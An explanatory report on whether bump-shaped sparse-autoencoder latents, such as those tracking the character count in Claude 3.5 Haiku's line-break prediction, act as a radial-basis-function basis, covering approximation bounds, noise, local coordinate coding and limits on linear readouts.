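# Bump-shaped latents as a basis for computing functions of a continuous variable

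## Latents that respond to a range of values, and what using them as a basis means

A bump-shaped latent is a component of a neural network's activity that is present only when some continuous quantity lies within a limited range. The quantity might be a year, a temperature or the number of characters on a line of text. These latents tend to come in families whose overlapping ranges together cover all the values of the quantity. Applied mathematicians have long used families of overlapping bumps, called radial basis functions, because a weighted sum of them can approximate a very wide class of functions. This suggests the proposal that the bumps in a network may also serve as a basis, a set of building blocks from which later layers compute thresholds, comparisons or table lookups.

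### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as a series of layers working on one running vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's entries as input and adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single entry need not mean anything, because one could rotate the entire space, and the weights that connect to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Meaning therefore attaches to directions or other shapes in the space.

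The layers are made up of MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons and attention heads. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function that keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones, and adds the result back along a fixed direction. An attention head moves information between tokens. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix, converts the scores into proportions with the softmax function, and adds information from the other tokens to the current token in those proportions. A reader of a variable is any component that uses it, including the output layer, which predicts the next token. A linear readout is a weighted sum plus a constant, and a nonlinear readout then applies a threshold, a product or a softmax.

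Since single entries mean little, researchers look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on activation vectors collected from the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to a one-layer transformer, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) followed a similar recipe: sample activations, train the autoencoder so that its weights form a dictionary, then interpret the entries. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, lightly adapted, an SAE turns an activation vector h into a longer list z and then into a reconstruction ĥ:

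z = ReLU(hW)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the K entries of the dictionary is a latent. The number zᵢ is the latent's activation, and the vector dᵢ is its decoder direction. Each latent adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction ĥ in proportion to its activation. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping almost all the activations at zero for any given input.

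The base model stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) points out, so the list z exists only in the SAE and the network goes on computing with h. However, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses in its computation. The reconstruction can also be quite rough. On the prompts in that study, the SAEs left 6% of the variance in the residual stream unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

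One can find out what a latent responds to by plotting a tuning curve, a method from neuroscience. This involves grouping many inputs by the value of some variable and plotting the latent's average activation in each group. A latent is bump-shaped if the curve rises and falls around one value.

### Ten latents for one count

This report's recurring example comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The variable is the number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. Ten of the ten million latents in a crosscoder (a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once) had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with this count.

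One of the ten latents is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters, and a neighbour from roughly 45 to 65. At 40 characters only the first is active, at 50 both are, and at 60 only the second is. Their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either range does alone. At most counts about two of the ten are active. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the latents represent the count more precisely near the start of a line than near the end. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons in animal brains that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

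### Three ways to encode a number

What might the network itself be holding, when an SAE returns ten bumps? There are three candidates.

The simplest way to represent a count is along a single direction. The activation vector is b + x·d, where x is the count and b and d are fixed vectors, so the vector moves along a straight line as the count increases. One weighted sum of its entries is enough to read off the count.

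A curve code represents the count as a position along a curve rather than a straight line. The curve twists through several dimensions, so the vectors for two counts that are far apart may point in quite different directions.

A bump basis is more like a long corridor with a row of lamps that brighten as someone approaches and dim as the person walks on. The pattern of brightness gives the position. Written out, the code for x is the list

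(φ₁(x), φ₂(x), …, φₙ(x))

where each φᵢ is a bump with its own centre. In the fullest version, every bump has a direction in the activation space to itself, at right angles to the others, and a reader can pick out any lamp without interference from the rest. That version is expensive. Giving each of 150 counts its own direction would take 150 dimensions for one variable, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model does better with something between this extreme and a single line.

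In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weighted sum fitted to the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The fit shows that the vector's component along one direction increases steadily with the count. The vector may also change in other directions, so the counts could lie along a curve rather than a straight line. On a spiral staircase, for example, height tells you almost exactly how many steps you have climbed, even though the staircase turns all the way up.

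The term "linear" is also ambiguous when applied to representations. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two meanings that earlier work had conflated. A feature may be one-dimensional, or it may behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A curve code can be linear in the mathematical sense without being one-dimensional.

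### One set of activations, two descriptions

The curve and the bumps can be compatible descriptions. The two neighbouring latents have decoder directions d₁ and d₂. When the count is 40, the reconstruction points along d₁. As the count rises to 60, the first latent's activation falls while the second's rises, so the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ turns towards d₂. Across the whole family of latents, the reconstruction traces a bent path with the ten decoder directions as its anchor points. In Haiku, that path follows the average activation vectors closely, with slight kinks near the anchors.

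One can also start from the curve and divide it into overlapping stretches, each with its own latent. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. Each latent is localised, and the latents' joint activity encodes the position on the curve. This report uses "curve" where they, like much of the literature, use "manifold"; they concede that nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

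There is a reason why the two go together. Suppose the activation vector moved along a straight line as the count grew. Any weighted sum of its entries would then rise or fall at a constant rate, and applying ReLU would leave a ramp. It could never give a bump. On a bent path the vector can turn towards a latent's input weights and then away from them, and the same weighted sum goes up and comes down again. (Some SAEs keep only the few largest activations for each input, and there competition between latents can cut a ramp short, so a bump is not quite proof of a bend.)

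Choosing between the two descriptions is partly a matter of judgement. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday by a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a curve over a collection of separate features that happen to occur together. He also asks whether some set of anchor points is special. Every point on a curve defines a direction, so in principle there are infinitely many candidates, and a dictionary includes only a handful. For the character count, the choice doesn't seem arbitrary, since dictionaries of different sizes learned similar ranges. But the network may still work with the curve directly, even if the dictionaries describe its activations consistently.

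### Radial basis functions

A radial basis function (RBF) is a function whose output depends only on the distance between its input and a fixed centre. For a single variable x and a centre c, that means a function of |x − c|. The best-known example is the Gaussian bump,

φ(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 on both sides, at a rate set by the width σ. An RBF network has a layer of such functions followed by a weighted sum:

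s(x) = w₀ + w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

Only the bumps are nonlinear. Once their centres and widths are fixed, choosing the weights that make the network compute a particular function is a linear algebra problem.

For example, suppose three triangular bumps are centred at counts of 40, 50 and 60, each with height 1 at its centre, one half at a distance of 10, and zero from a distance of 20 onwards. We want an output of 1 at a count of 50 and 0 at the other two centres. A weight of 1 on the middle bump alone would give the right output at 50 but one half at 40 and 60. The three required outputs give three equations in the three weights, and the solution is −1, 2, −1, where the negative weights cancel the overlap between bumps.

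The same procedure works for any number of examples in any number of dimensions. *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks* (Broomhead and Lowe, 1988) recast this interpolation method as a neural network. In *Radial Basis Function Networks* (2015), Lowe recalls that the idea came from a talk by the Cambridge mathematician M. J. D. Powell, which Broomhead had attended. If the data points are distinct and each has one function centred on it, the equations for the weights have exactly one solution for a large class of functions. Fitting every point exactly also means fitting the noise, so Broomhead and Lowe used fewer centres than data points and chose the weights that gave the smallest squared error. This was attractive at the time because the search for those weights cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, as the training of ordinary multilayer networks could.

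In *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, Poggio and Girosi (1989) derived similar networks in a different way, by looking for the function that best trades off closeness to the examples against smoothness. For suitable measures of smoothness, that function is again a weighted sum of radial functions, which can be Gaussians. Their account is the closest to the present subject. It includes the case of a single number coded as a row of Gaussian activations, and it explains that this code is useful because the bumps supply enough nonlinearity for the remaining step to be linear. They also regard such networks as an extension of look-up tables, in which each centre is a stored case and the overlap between bumps fills in values between cases.

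These networks differ from SAE latents in some ways. RBFs need not be bumps. Lowe calls it a mistake to assume that they are local and Gaussian, and says that this choice is often poor numerically. The term "bump basis" covers only the local kind. The latents for the character count get wider along the line, whereas the 1988 network used one shape for every centre. An RBF unit measures the distance to its centre, while a latent applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activation vector and looks like an RBF only when plotted against the count.

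### Three claims about bumps

"The network uses bumps as a basis" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

- The shape claim: the latents have bump-shaped tuning curves. Measuring average activations can establish this.
- The sufficiency claim: some weighted sum of the latents' activations gives the function in question, for example whether the line has passed 50 characters. This is a matter of mathematics, or of fitting weights on a computer.
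- The use claim: a reader inside the network obtains the function from the bumps. Supporting it takes evidence about the reader's weights, and about what happens to its output when someone alters the activations.

The sufficiency claim follows fairly cheaply from the shape claim when the bumps are narrow enough and cover the range. Neither gets us to the use claim, because no reader has access to z. What makes the step tempting is a piece of algebra. If a reader takes a weighted sum of the reconstruction ĥ with weight vector w, the result (leaving aside the constant) is

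w·ĥ = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + z_K(w·d_K)

which has exactly the form of an RBF network's output, with w·dᵢ as the weights. Every linear readout of a variable that an SAE has tiled is therefore a weighted sum of bumps, whatever the network is doing. If the use claim is to have any content, the bumps have to explain something about the computation that a line or a curve would not.

Whether a network needs the bumps as a basis depends on the function, on what the component that reads the variable can compute, and on how many dimensions the network can spare for one variable. A single direction is enough to pass on a multiple of the character count, or for one MLP neuron with a threshold to test whether the count exceeds 50. A weighted sum of bumps can produce a function that assigns an unrelated output to each range of counts, which a weighted sum along a single direction cannot. But a layer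 with thousands of neurons, each with its own threshold, may be able to build such a function from the single direction.

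## What a weighted sum of bumps can compute

The sufficiency claim belongs to approximation theory. The simplest way to study it is to give the reader free access to the bumps, so that any weight can go on any of them. (A real layer has only the activation vector to work with, which may rule some weights out.) Write c for the character count. The reader's output then has the form of an RBF network's:

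y(c) = a₁φ₁(c) + a₂φ₂(c) + … + aₙφₙ(c)

where aᵢ is the weight on bump i. Only the weights change from one function to another.

### The universal approximation theorem

A family of functions is a universal approximator if its members can approximate any function in a broad class to within any chosen tolerance. Park and Sandberg (1991) proved in *Universal Approximation Using Radial-Basis-Function Networks* that RBF networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators, even when all the units share one width.

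The conditions on the shape of the units are mild. According to Marrero (2025), in *Relaxed conditions for universal approximation by radial basis function neural networks*, the radial function should be bounded, continuous almost everywhere, and integrable with a nonzero integral. Under these conditions, a kind of average error over the inputs can be made as small as desired. Marrero also describes a later result by Liao and colleagues that gives the same guarantee for the worst-case error on continuous functions, mainly requiring that the radial function is not a polynomial. Universality therefore gives no special reason to prefer bumps, since many functions that grow steadily with distance from their centre would also work.

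The standard proof has two steps. The first blurs the target function slightly by averaging it against a very narrow bump. The blurred function is a continuous mixture of shifted bumps, so the second step approximates it with a sum of bumps centred on a fine grid, with weights proportional to the target's values at those centres. Greater accuracy requires narrower bumps and more of them. Kůrková and Kainen (2014), in *Comparing fixed and variable-width Gaussian networks*, point out that this proof requires arbitrarily small widths but the theorem does not. Mhaskar had shown in 1995 that sums of Gaussians of any single fixed width can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. His argument uses derivatives of the Gaussian. Approximating a derivative with bumps means subtracting two bumps with nearly the same centre and dividing by the small gap between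 their centres, which requires very large weights of opposite sign.

The theorem leaves open how many bumps a given function needs and how large the weights become. Both matter in a network, because it has limited room for bumps and its activations are always somewhat noisy. The theorem also lets us add bumps until the approximation is good enough, whereas a component that reads from the bumps in a trained network can use only those already there.

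### Ten triangular bumps

In this example, ten triangular bumps have centres at 7.5, 22.5, 37.5 and so on up to 142.5. Each has height 1 at its centre and falls linearly to zero at the neighbouring centres, 15 characters away. The first bump stays at height 1 below 7.5, and the last stays at height 1 above 142.5. The ten activations then add up to 1 at every count.

Numerical analysts call these bumps hat functions. According to the textbook section *Piecewise linear interpolation*, they form a basis for the continuous functions that are linear between neighbouring centres, so no smaller set could produce all of those functions. Each bump's weight is the output wanted at its centre, because that bump has activation 1 there and all the others have activation 0. Finding the weights therefore doesn't require solving simultaneous equations, as it did for the wider bumps in the earlier example.

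The two neighbouring Claude 3.5 Haiku latents described earlier overlap in a similar way, each extending to about the other's midpoint. The real tuning curves are smooth and unequal in width, so the triangles are only a model of them.

Here are the weights for four functions:

| Centre | 7.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 112.5 | 127.5 | 142.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
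| Threshold at 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold at 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Band from 60 to 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

With the first set of weights, the output is 0 up to a count of 67.5, rises linearly to 1 at 82.5, and stays there. It crosses one half at 75, so a later nonlinearity that compares the output with one half turns this 15-character ramp into a sharp test of whether the count is above 75.

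The threshold at 70 falls between two centres but not midway. With weights of only 0 and 1, the output would cross one half at 60 or 75. An intermediate weight a on the bump at 67.5 can move the crossing to 70. At a count of 70, that bump has activation 5/6 and its neighbour at 82.5 has activation 1/6, so the output is 5a/6 + 1/6, which equals one half when a = 0.4. The same method can place a threshold at any count between the first and last centres. The bumps' spacing limits only how steeply the output rises there.

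The band detector puts weight 1 on two neighbouring bumps. Its output is above one half for counts between 60 and 90 and below one half elsewhere. A weighted sum along a single direction cannot do this, even with a threshold after it.

The lookup weights are the first ten digits of pi, chosen because they follow no pattern. The output is correct at the centres and a blend in between. At a count of 75 it is 7, halfway between 5 and 9, although 7 appears nowhere in the table. Blending is usually desirable for a quantity like a temperature correction, but it makes no sense for unrelated categories. Those can be handled by computing a separate weighted sum for each category and picking the largest. If each category has a weight of 1 on its own bump and 0 on the others, the chosen category changes exactly midway between centres.

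### Functions that change too quickly

How accurate is the output between centres? Rutgers University's *MATH 573 Lecture Notes* give a bound for hat functions. If Δ is the spacing between centres and y″ is the second derivative of the target, which measures how sharply it bends, then

error ≤ (Δ²/8) × (largest value of |y″|)

A straight line has a second derivative of zero, so the bumps reproduce it exactly between the first and last centres. For a sine wave of height 1 and period P, the largest second derivative is (2π/P)². With a spacing of 15 characters, the error bound is about 0.05 for a period of 150 characters and 0.31 for a period of 60. For a period of 20 it is 2.8, which is uninformative because two values between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

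For the wave with period 60, the bound is close to the actual error. The wave sin(2πc/60) peaks at a count of 15, midway between the centres at 7.5 and 22.5. It equals 0.71 at both centres, so the output stays flat at 0.71 between them and misses the peak by 0.29. The approximation is much worse for the wave with period 20. At all ten centres, sin(2πc/20) has the same values as sin(2πc/60). Setting each weight to the wave's value at its centre therefore gives the same ten weights for both waves, and the output follows the slower one, an effect called aliasing. Other weights would reduce the average error, but the output still couldn't follow a wave that completes most of a cycle between one centre and the next.

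According to *Piecewise linear interpolation*, using ten times as many evenly spaced centres makes the result about a hundred times more accurate. Lowering the bound for the period of 20 to 0.05 would require a spacing of 2 characters, which takes about 70 bumps. The Rutgers notes also give the bound for each interval separately, so it applies to uneven spacing. If latents are twice as far apart near the end of a line as near the start, the error bound near the end is four times as large for the same amount of bending.

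The bound does not cover a sharp step, because a step has no finite second derivative. A continuous output has to pass through intermediate values at the step. Narrower bumps shorten the stretch over which it does so, but they never remove the error at the step.

A weighted sum of the ten bumps cannot compute parity, which is whether the count is odd or even. The output is a straight line between neighbouring centres, so its value at 71 must be the average of its values at 70 and 72. Parity is 0, 1 and 0 at these three counts, so the output is off by at least one half at one of them, whatever the weights. A constant output of one half has a largest error no worse than that. Adding a threshold afterwards doesn't work either, because each of the output's nine sloping pieces can cross one half only once, while parity changes 149 times between 1 and 150.

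The number of bumps also limits which functions a weighted sum can compute. A function on 150 counts is a list of 150 independent numbers, and a weighted sum of ten bumps can produce only a ten-dimensional set of such lists. With 150 bumps, one for each count, it can produce every function, and the bumps act as a look-up table. With an intermediate number of bumps, the sum works well for functions that change little over the width of a bump, and for unrelated outputs that each apply to a range of counts at least that wide.

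Kůrková and Kainen note that a triangular bump is equal to a sum of three narrower ones: a full-height bump of half the width at the same centre, and two half-height bumps centred midway down its slopes. Nineteen bumps at half the spacing can therefore compute everything the ten can. This matters for the use claim because knowing the function a reader computes is not enough to tell which set of bumps it came from. For Gaussian bumps, Kůrková and Kainen prove that two finite sums are equal only if they have the same centres, widths and weights. But this result requires exact equality, and they also show that Gaussians of one width can approximate a sum of Gaussians of other widths as closely as one likes.

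### Width, overlap and noise

Each triangular bump extends exactly to the next centre. If the bumps reached only 10 characters instead of 15, their total activation would drop to one half between centres, and even a constant output would have dips. If they reached less than 7.5 characters, some counts would activate no bump.

Wider bumps have the opposite problem. Neighbouring bumps respond almost identically, so the reader needs large weights to exploit the small differences between them. *Stable and accurate least squares radial basis function approximations on bounded domains* (2022) explains that flatter radial functions generally approximate better, but the equations for their weights become ill-conditioned, so small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. This happens because the method builds the answer from nearly flat functions with large, oscillating coefficients.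 The interpolation problem itself is well posed, and other ways of computing the same answer can avoid the difficulty, but a reader that forms a weighted sum of the bumps cannot use them.

The effect can be extreme. Suppose an endless row of Gaussian bumps, 15 characters apart, has to produce outputs that alternate between +1 and −1 from one centre to the next. By symmetry the weights alternate too, and all have the same size, which is

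1 / (1 − 2e^(−r) + 2e^(−4r) − 2e^(−9r) + …), with r = Δ²/2σ²

The weights are about 1.4 when the width σ is half the spacing, about 28 when σ equals the spacing, and about 37 million when σ is twice the spacing. The universal approximation theorem covers all three widths, but no network could use the largest one for this purpose.

Noise sets the practical limit on the weights. If every activation carries independent noise of the same size, the noise in the output is that size multiplied by

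√(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

With weights of around 28 on ten bumps, noise of 0.01 on each bump would add noise of about 0.9 to an output that should be +1 or −1.

For the threshold at 75, suppose the noise on each triangular bump has a standard deviation of 0.1. Five of the weights are 1, so the output noise is 0.22. The output rises by 1/15 per character near the threshold, so the crossing point varies by about 3.4 characters. Subtracting one half from every weight reduces this variation. Because the activations add up to 1, the subtraction only lowers the output by one half, and the test becomes whether the output exceeds zero. The weights are now −½ and +½ rather than 0 and 1, and the crossing point varies by about 2.4 characters. Using four times as many bumps at a quarter of the spacing would halve that. If only the active bumps are noisy, the crossing point for the original ten bumps with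 these weights varies by about 1.1 characters, since just two bumps are active near the threshold.

Wide bumps work better for functions that vary slowly, because several are active at once, each needs only a small weight, and their independent errors partly cancel. The best width therefore depends on the function the reader computes, and one family of bumps that serves several readers will be a compromise.

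### Local coordinate coding

The bumps are functions of the count, and in an SAE they are also the coefficients that rebuild a point in activation space from a few anchors. Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009) proved a theorem for this setting in *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*. They were working on ordinary machine learning with many unlabelled examples and few labelled ones, and wanted to turn a difficult nonlinear problem into a linear one.

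Their construction uses anchor points v₁, …, v_K in the space. A coding assigns each point h a weight γᵢ for each anchor, with the weights adding up to 1, and rebuilds the point as ĥ = γ₁v₁ + … + γ_K v_K. Let f be a smooth function of h. The proposed approximation to f(h) is a weighted sum of the coefficients, in which the weight on each coefficient is the value of f at its anchor. For functions with bounded second derivatives, the theorem bounds the error by

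|f(h) − Σ γᵢ f(vᵢ)| ≤ α‖h − ĥ‖ + β Σ |γᵢ| ‖vᵢ − ĥ‖²

where α is the steepest slope of f and β measures how strongly it bends.

The reconstruction term, α‖h − ĥ‖, accounts for the distance between the point and its reconstruction. If f is steep, a small reconstruction error can change the value of f a lot. The locality term, β Σ |γᵢ| ‖vᵢ − ĥ‖², is small when every anchor with a substantial coefficient lies near the point. It grows with the square of the distance, so a single distant anchor can add more to it than several close ones.

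Yu and Zhang (2009) give the proof in *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*. Replacing f(h) by f(ĥ) adds an error of at most the reconstruction term. The proof then approximates f near ĥ by its tangent. Because the coefficients add up to 1 and the anchors' weighted average is ĥ, the errors from the tangent's slope cancel across the anchors. The remaining error comes from the curvature of f and gives the locality term.

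The ten triangular bumps are a special case of the theorem. Their centres are the anchors, and between the first and last centres the coefficients reconstruct the count exactly, so the reconstruction term is zero. For a count between two centres, the weighted sum of squared distances to the two centres is at most Δ²/4. With β equal to half the largest second derivative, the theorem gives the bound of Δ²/8 times the largest second derivative.

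Yu and colleagues prove that the number of anchors needed depends on the intrinsic dimension of the set on which the data lie, which is 1 for a curve, and not on the dimension of the surrounding space. For a smooth curve, halving the spacing takes about twice as many anchors and cuts the error to about a quarter. If a count is represented along a curve in a space of thousands of dimensions, the number of anchors it needs therefore depends on how long the curve is and how much it bends.

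Vector quantization has no overlap. Each point activates only its nearest anchor, so the output is a staircase. Yu and Zhang class it as a zeroth-order method and local coordinate coding as a first-order one. For the sine wave with period 150, ten flat, non-overlapping steps would be off by up to 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the ten overlapping triangles.

### Where SAE latents depart from the theorem

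The theorem does not directly apply to SAE latents, even though an SAE also rebuilds a point from a few dictionary entries. The theorem assumes that the coefficients add up to 1, but the usual training of an SAE does not enforce this, and rebuilding points on a curved path can require a different total. For example, suppose two anchors lie 60 degrees apart on a circular arc centered on the origin. To rebuild the point halfway along the arc, each anchor needs a coefficient of 0.58, and the total is 1.15.

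For example, when f = 1, the theorem's recipe gives every coefficient a weight of 1, so the output is the sum of the coefficients and varies with it, even though f is constant. More generally, if the coefficients sum to S, the proof has an extra error term equal to (S − 1) times the value at the origin of the tangent to f at ĥ. Dividing each activation by the total would remove this error, but a weighted sum can't compute that division.

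The condition ensures that the coding does not depend on where one places the origin. Yu and Zhang suggest that it matters less if the origin is well chosen and all the points lie close to it, and they allow one to drop the condition in practice. An SAE reader can also use weights other than the values of f at the anchors, and fitted weights can absorb part of the error. So a sum that differs from 1 weakens the guarantee but does not show that a weighted sum of latents would perform badly.

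The reconstruction term may be a bigger problem, since an SAE can leave a large share of the variance unexplained. If the unexplained part contains information about the count, no readout of the latents is guaranteed to recover it. But the error may not affect a function of the count alone if the missing information is about something else.

SAE training doesn't guarantee locality either, because it rewards sparsity, which limits how many latents are active but not how far they are from the point. Yu and colleagues tested the difference on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. They coded its points with 128 anchors, fitted a linear readout to 500 labelled examples of a nonlinear function, and tested it on 10,000 other points. With the same random anchors, the root-mean-square error was 4.394 for ordinary sparse coding and 0.499 for local coordinate coding. When each method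 learned its own anchors, the errors were 4.661 and 0.201. Sparse coding had given weight to anchors far from the point, which local coordinate coding penalises.

On real data the gap was much smaller. For handwritten digits, with 4,096 anchors, a linear classifier made 2.02% errors on sparse codes and 1.90% on local ones, against 12.0% on the raw images. Yu and Zhang found that the sparse codes for the digits happened to be mostly local. They conclude that locality makes the linear readout work, and that sparse codes succeed when they are local. Tuning curves can show whether a family of latents is local with respect to the count. It is local if each latent has one narrow bump, whereas a latent with two distant bumps would contribute the same weight to unrelated counts.

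### The sparse manifold transform

Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, applied the same idea to sparse codes of images. They treat dictionary entries as landmarks on a smooth surface, with the sparse coefficients interpolating between nearby landmarks. Multiplying the coefficients by a matrix P gives weighted sums of them. Each row of P contains one weight per landmark, so it defines a function on the surface just as the weights a₁, …, aₙ define y(c).

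Chen and colleagues choose the weight matrix P so that smooth motion in the input produces a nearly straight path in the output. In one demonstration, a point moved in straight lines among 300 landmarks on a flat disc, and the method learned 21 rows of weights. Two of the rows were ramps in perpendicular directions, which are enough to locate a single point. The others varied more rapidly across the disc. On patches of natural video, a dictionary of 4,000 entries gave coefficients that changed abruptly from frame to frame, while 200 weighted sums of them changed smoothly. They observe that the sums can change smoothly only because the coefficients change in a locally linear way as the image changes.

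The rapidly varying rows are there because an image patch can contain several edges at once, each with its own position. A bump code can represent this by activating two separate groups of bumps. On a single direction, the two values would add up, so counts of 30 and 120 would be indistinguishable from counts of 70 and 80. Using all 21 rows, Chen and colleagues recovered four points on the disc at the same time, although the points shifted slightly. When counts of 30 and 120 are both present, however, a weighted sum of bumps can only output y(30) + y(120), the sum of the two separate answers.

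### Two variables

Many tasks depend on two quantities. To predict a line break, for instance, a model has to relate the character count c to the line width k. Suppose each has its own family of ten bumps, φᵢ(c) and ψⱼ(k). A weighted sum over all twenty always has the form

y(c, k) = u(c) + v(k)

where u and v are functions of one variable each. This additive form is enough to test whether the count exceeds the width. Take u(c) = c and v(k) = −k, and check whether the sum is above zero. The weights are the centres of the bumps, with a minus sign for the width, and the result is exact apart from the flat stretches at the two ends. Bumps offer no advantage for this task over a single direction for each variable.

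An additive sum followed by one threshold cannot test whether the two variables are equal, however many bumps each variable has. For any two different values p and q, u(p) + v(p) and u(q) + v(q) would have to be above the threshold, and u(p) + v(q) and u(q) + v(p) below it. This is impossible because the first two expressions have the same total as the last two.

The general solution is to use one unit for each pair of bumps, with the product φᵢ(c)ψⱼ(k) as its activation. With ten bumps for each variable, this takes 100 units. Each unit responds only when the count is near one centre and the width is near another, so a reader can produce any two-way table at this resolution by setting each unit's weight to the output wanted for that combination. A Gaussian of the distance to a centre in the plane is already such a product, with one Gaussian for each coordinate, a fact Kůrková and Kainen use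 in their proofs.

Representing every table requires all hundred units, since Kůrková and Kainen prove that the products of two linearly independent families are themselves linearly independent. The additive sums span only 19 dimensions, because both families can produce the same constant function.

Even with the products, an equality test is only as precise as the bumps allow. Suppose the test gives weight 1 to the ten units that pair matching centres and 0 to the rest. When the count and the width are both 67.5, the output is 1. When both are 75, two bumps are half active for each variable, and the output is ¼ + ¼ = ½. A count of 67.5 with a width of 75 also gives ½, so the output does not distinguish this mismatch from the match at 75.

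A reader with another nonlinear layer can test equality with less computation. Three ReLU neurons receive the difference c − k, shifted by +1, 0 and −1, and the next weighted sum combines their outputs with weights of 1, −2 and 1 to form a narrow triangular bump around zero. For whole-number counts and widths, the result is exactly 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise. This works because equality depends only on the difference, so the method does not extend to a table with unrelated entries.

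A weighted sum cannot multiply, so an earlier nonlinear component has to supply the products or something close to them. An MLP neuron can compute ReLU(φᵢ(c) + ψⱼ(k) − 1). Like the product, this reaches 1 when both bumps peak and is zero when either bump is zero. Some neurons in the cortex also respond roughly multiplicatively. The number of units needed rises steeply with the number of variables. Three variables with ten bumps each would need 1,000 units to cover every combination. The local coordinate coding theorem implies that fewer units can be enough when the variables do not vary independently. If the width were always 80, for example, the combinations would lie along a single line, and ten units would cover it.

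## What the next layer can read from the activation vector itself

The readout could give each of the ten triangular bumps any weight because it had direct access to them. A layer inside a transformer receives only the activation vector h. If the bump shape depends on the ReLU in the SAE's encoder, a linear readout of h may be unable to weight the bumps separately.

### Ten latents, six free weights

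If the SAE reconstructs h well, a linear readout with weight vector w gives latent i the weight w·dᵢ, as in the earlier formula. Training can change these ten weights only by changing w. If the ten decoder directions span only six dimensions, one can freely choose the weights on six latents with linearly independent directions, and those six weights determine the other four.

For example, a circle in two dimensions might have four latents whose decoder directions point north, east, south and west. South is the opposite of north, so any w gives the southern latent the northern latent's weight with the sign reversed, and the same goes for east and west. No w can therefore give both north and south a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0, although those weights define an ordinary weighted sum of the four activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show more generally in *Stop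 Probing, Start Coding* that when a network packs many concepts into fewer dimensions, a boundary that is linear in the list of concepts can become nonlinear in the activation vector.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six dimensions hold 95% of the variance in the average activation vectors for the 150 counts. If the decoder directions lay entirely within those dimensions, a linear readout would have six free weights. Its constant term would add a seventh free parameter when the latents' activations sum to 1, because adding a constant then has the same effect as shifting the weights on all ten latents equally. The other 5% of the variance allows some further combinations, but reading a small component takes large weights, which also amplify noise.

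To measure how much this blurs the individual bumps, suppose there are ten linear readers, each meant to put a weight of 1 on its own latent and 0 on the other nine. Written as a table, their weights should form the ten-by-ten identity matrix, which has rank 10, but the actual table has rank 6 at most. The best rank-6 approximation has a total squared error of 4. If the error is equal across readers, each gives its own latent a weight of 0.6 and the others weights of about 0.16 in size, some positive and some negative. A similar rank argument underlies the main theorem of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026).

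In Haiku, the decoder directions of latents for neighbouring ranges of the count have positive cosine similarity. The similarity becomes negative for ranges further apart, then positive again for ranges further still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and attribute it to packing many vectors into few dimensions. A component in the next layer that is aligned with one decoder direction therefore also responds to distant counts.

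### Where the extra latents come from

SAEs find more latents than dimensions because their training rewards sparsity. If two decoder directions are at right angles and a point of length 1 lies midway between them, rebuilding the point takes an activation of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. A third direction through the point needs an activation of only 1. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to total activation, so adding the third latent can lower the training loss even though the other two already span the plane.

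*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that under this penalty an extra direction lowers the loss when the data fill a sphere. It also proves that when fewer latents can be active at once than the subspace has dimensions, the number of latents required grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. This second theorem assumes data that fill a patch of the sphere, so its growth rate doesn't carry over to a thin curve. But SAEs do spread a single subspace over many latents in practice. In the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE latents that respond to the names of months. When they trained a modified SAE whose units are subspaces rather than directions, one unit contained the whole ring of twelve months.

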